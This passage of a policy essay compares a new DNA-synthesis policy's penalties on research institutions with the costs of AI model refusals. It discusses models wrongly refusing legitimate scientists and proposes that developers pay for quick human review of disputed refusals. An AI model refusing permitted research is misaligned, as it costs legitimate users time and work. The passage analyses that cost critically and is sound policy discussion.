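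The harm from mistakes also falls unevenly. A wrongly refused scientist loses time, and the public suffers if a model helps an attacker, but the developer that set the threshold may bear little of either harm. The new DNA policy puts much of the burden on research institutions, which can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff, but it may also make them reluctant to approve legitimate work on dangerous pathogens. AI developers could instead share the burden of wrongful refusals, for example by paying for quick human review when a verified user objects.
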